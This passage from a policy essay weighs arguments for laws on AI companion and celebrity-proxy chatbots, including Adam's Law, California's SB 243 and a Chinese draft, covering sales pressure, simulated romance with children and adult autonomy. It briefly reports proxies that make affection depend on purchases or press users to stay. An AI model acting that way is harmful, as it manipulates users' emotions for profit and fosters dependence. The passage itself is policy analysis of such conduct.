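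Supporters can answer that much of what these laws regulate is selling. A rule that a proxy may not make its affection depend on a purchase restricts a sales method, which nobody needs in order to express an idea. Requiring disclosure of a commission adds information without removing any. This answer is weaker for the ban on simulated romance, so it matters that the ban covers only children. Adam's Law also regulates features rather than keeping children out, so it avoids much of the objection that led to the 2025 veto. OpenAI supported Adam's Law. The industry group TechNet opposed SB 243, while ArcaMax reports that Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight California withdrew their support for it because of "industry-friendly exemptions".

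The argument that adults should be free to choose is harder to answer. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) compares the Chinese draft with the laws in New York and California. The American approach lets adults decide how intimate to be with an AI and accept the consequences, and the law intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable within the relationship and puts social values into the design rules. On the American view, a man who pays $30 a month for a performer's AI twin needs no more protection than a man who buys romance novels.

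Just Security argues the opposite, that the United States should treat emotional dependence as a risk at every age, preferably through federal law. The evidence supports that view more than the present laws do. Kirk and colleagues' trial, which gives the best evidence of growing dependency, recruited only adults, yet California's strictest limits will cover only users under 18. The law could give adults the same time limits and restrictions on sales pressure as defaults that they could switch off, since few people would want the state to decide how long an adult may talk to a singer's proxy. Operators would have to let adults make that choice in advance, before the proxy could ask them to stay.
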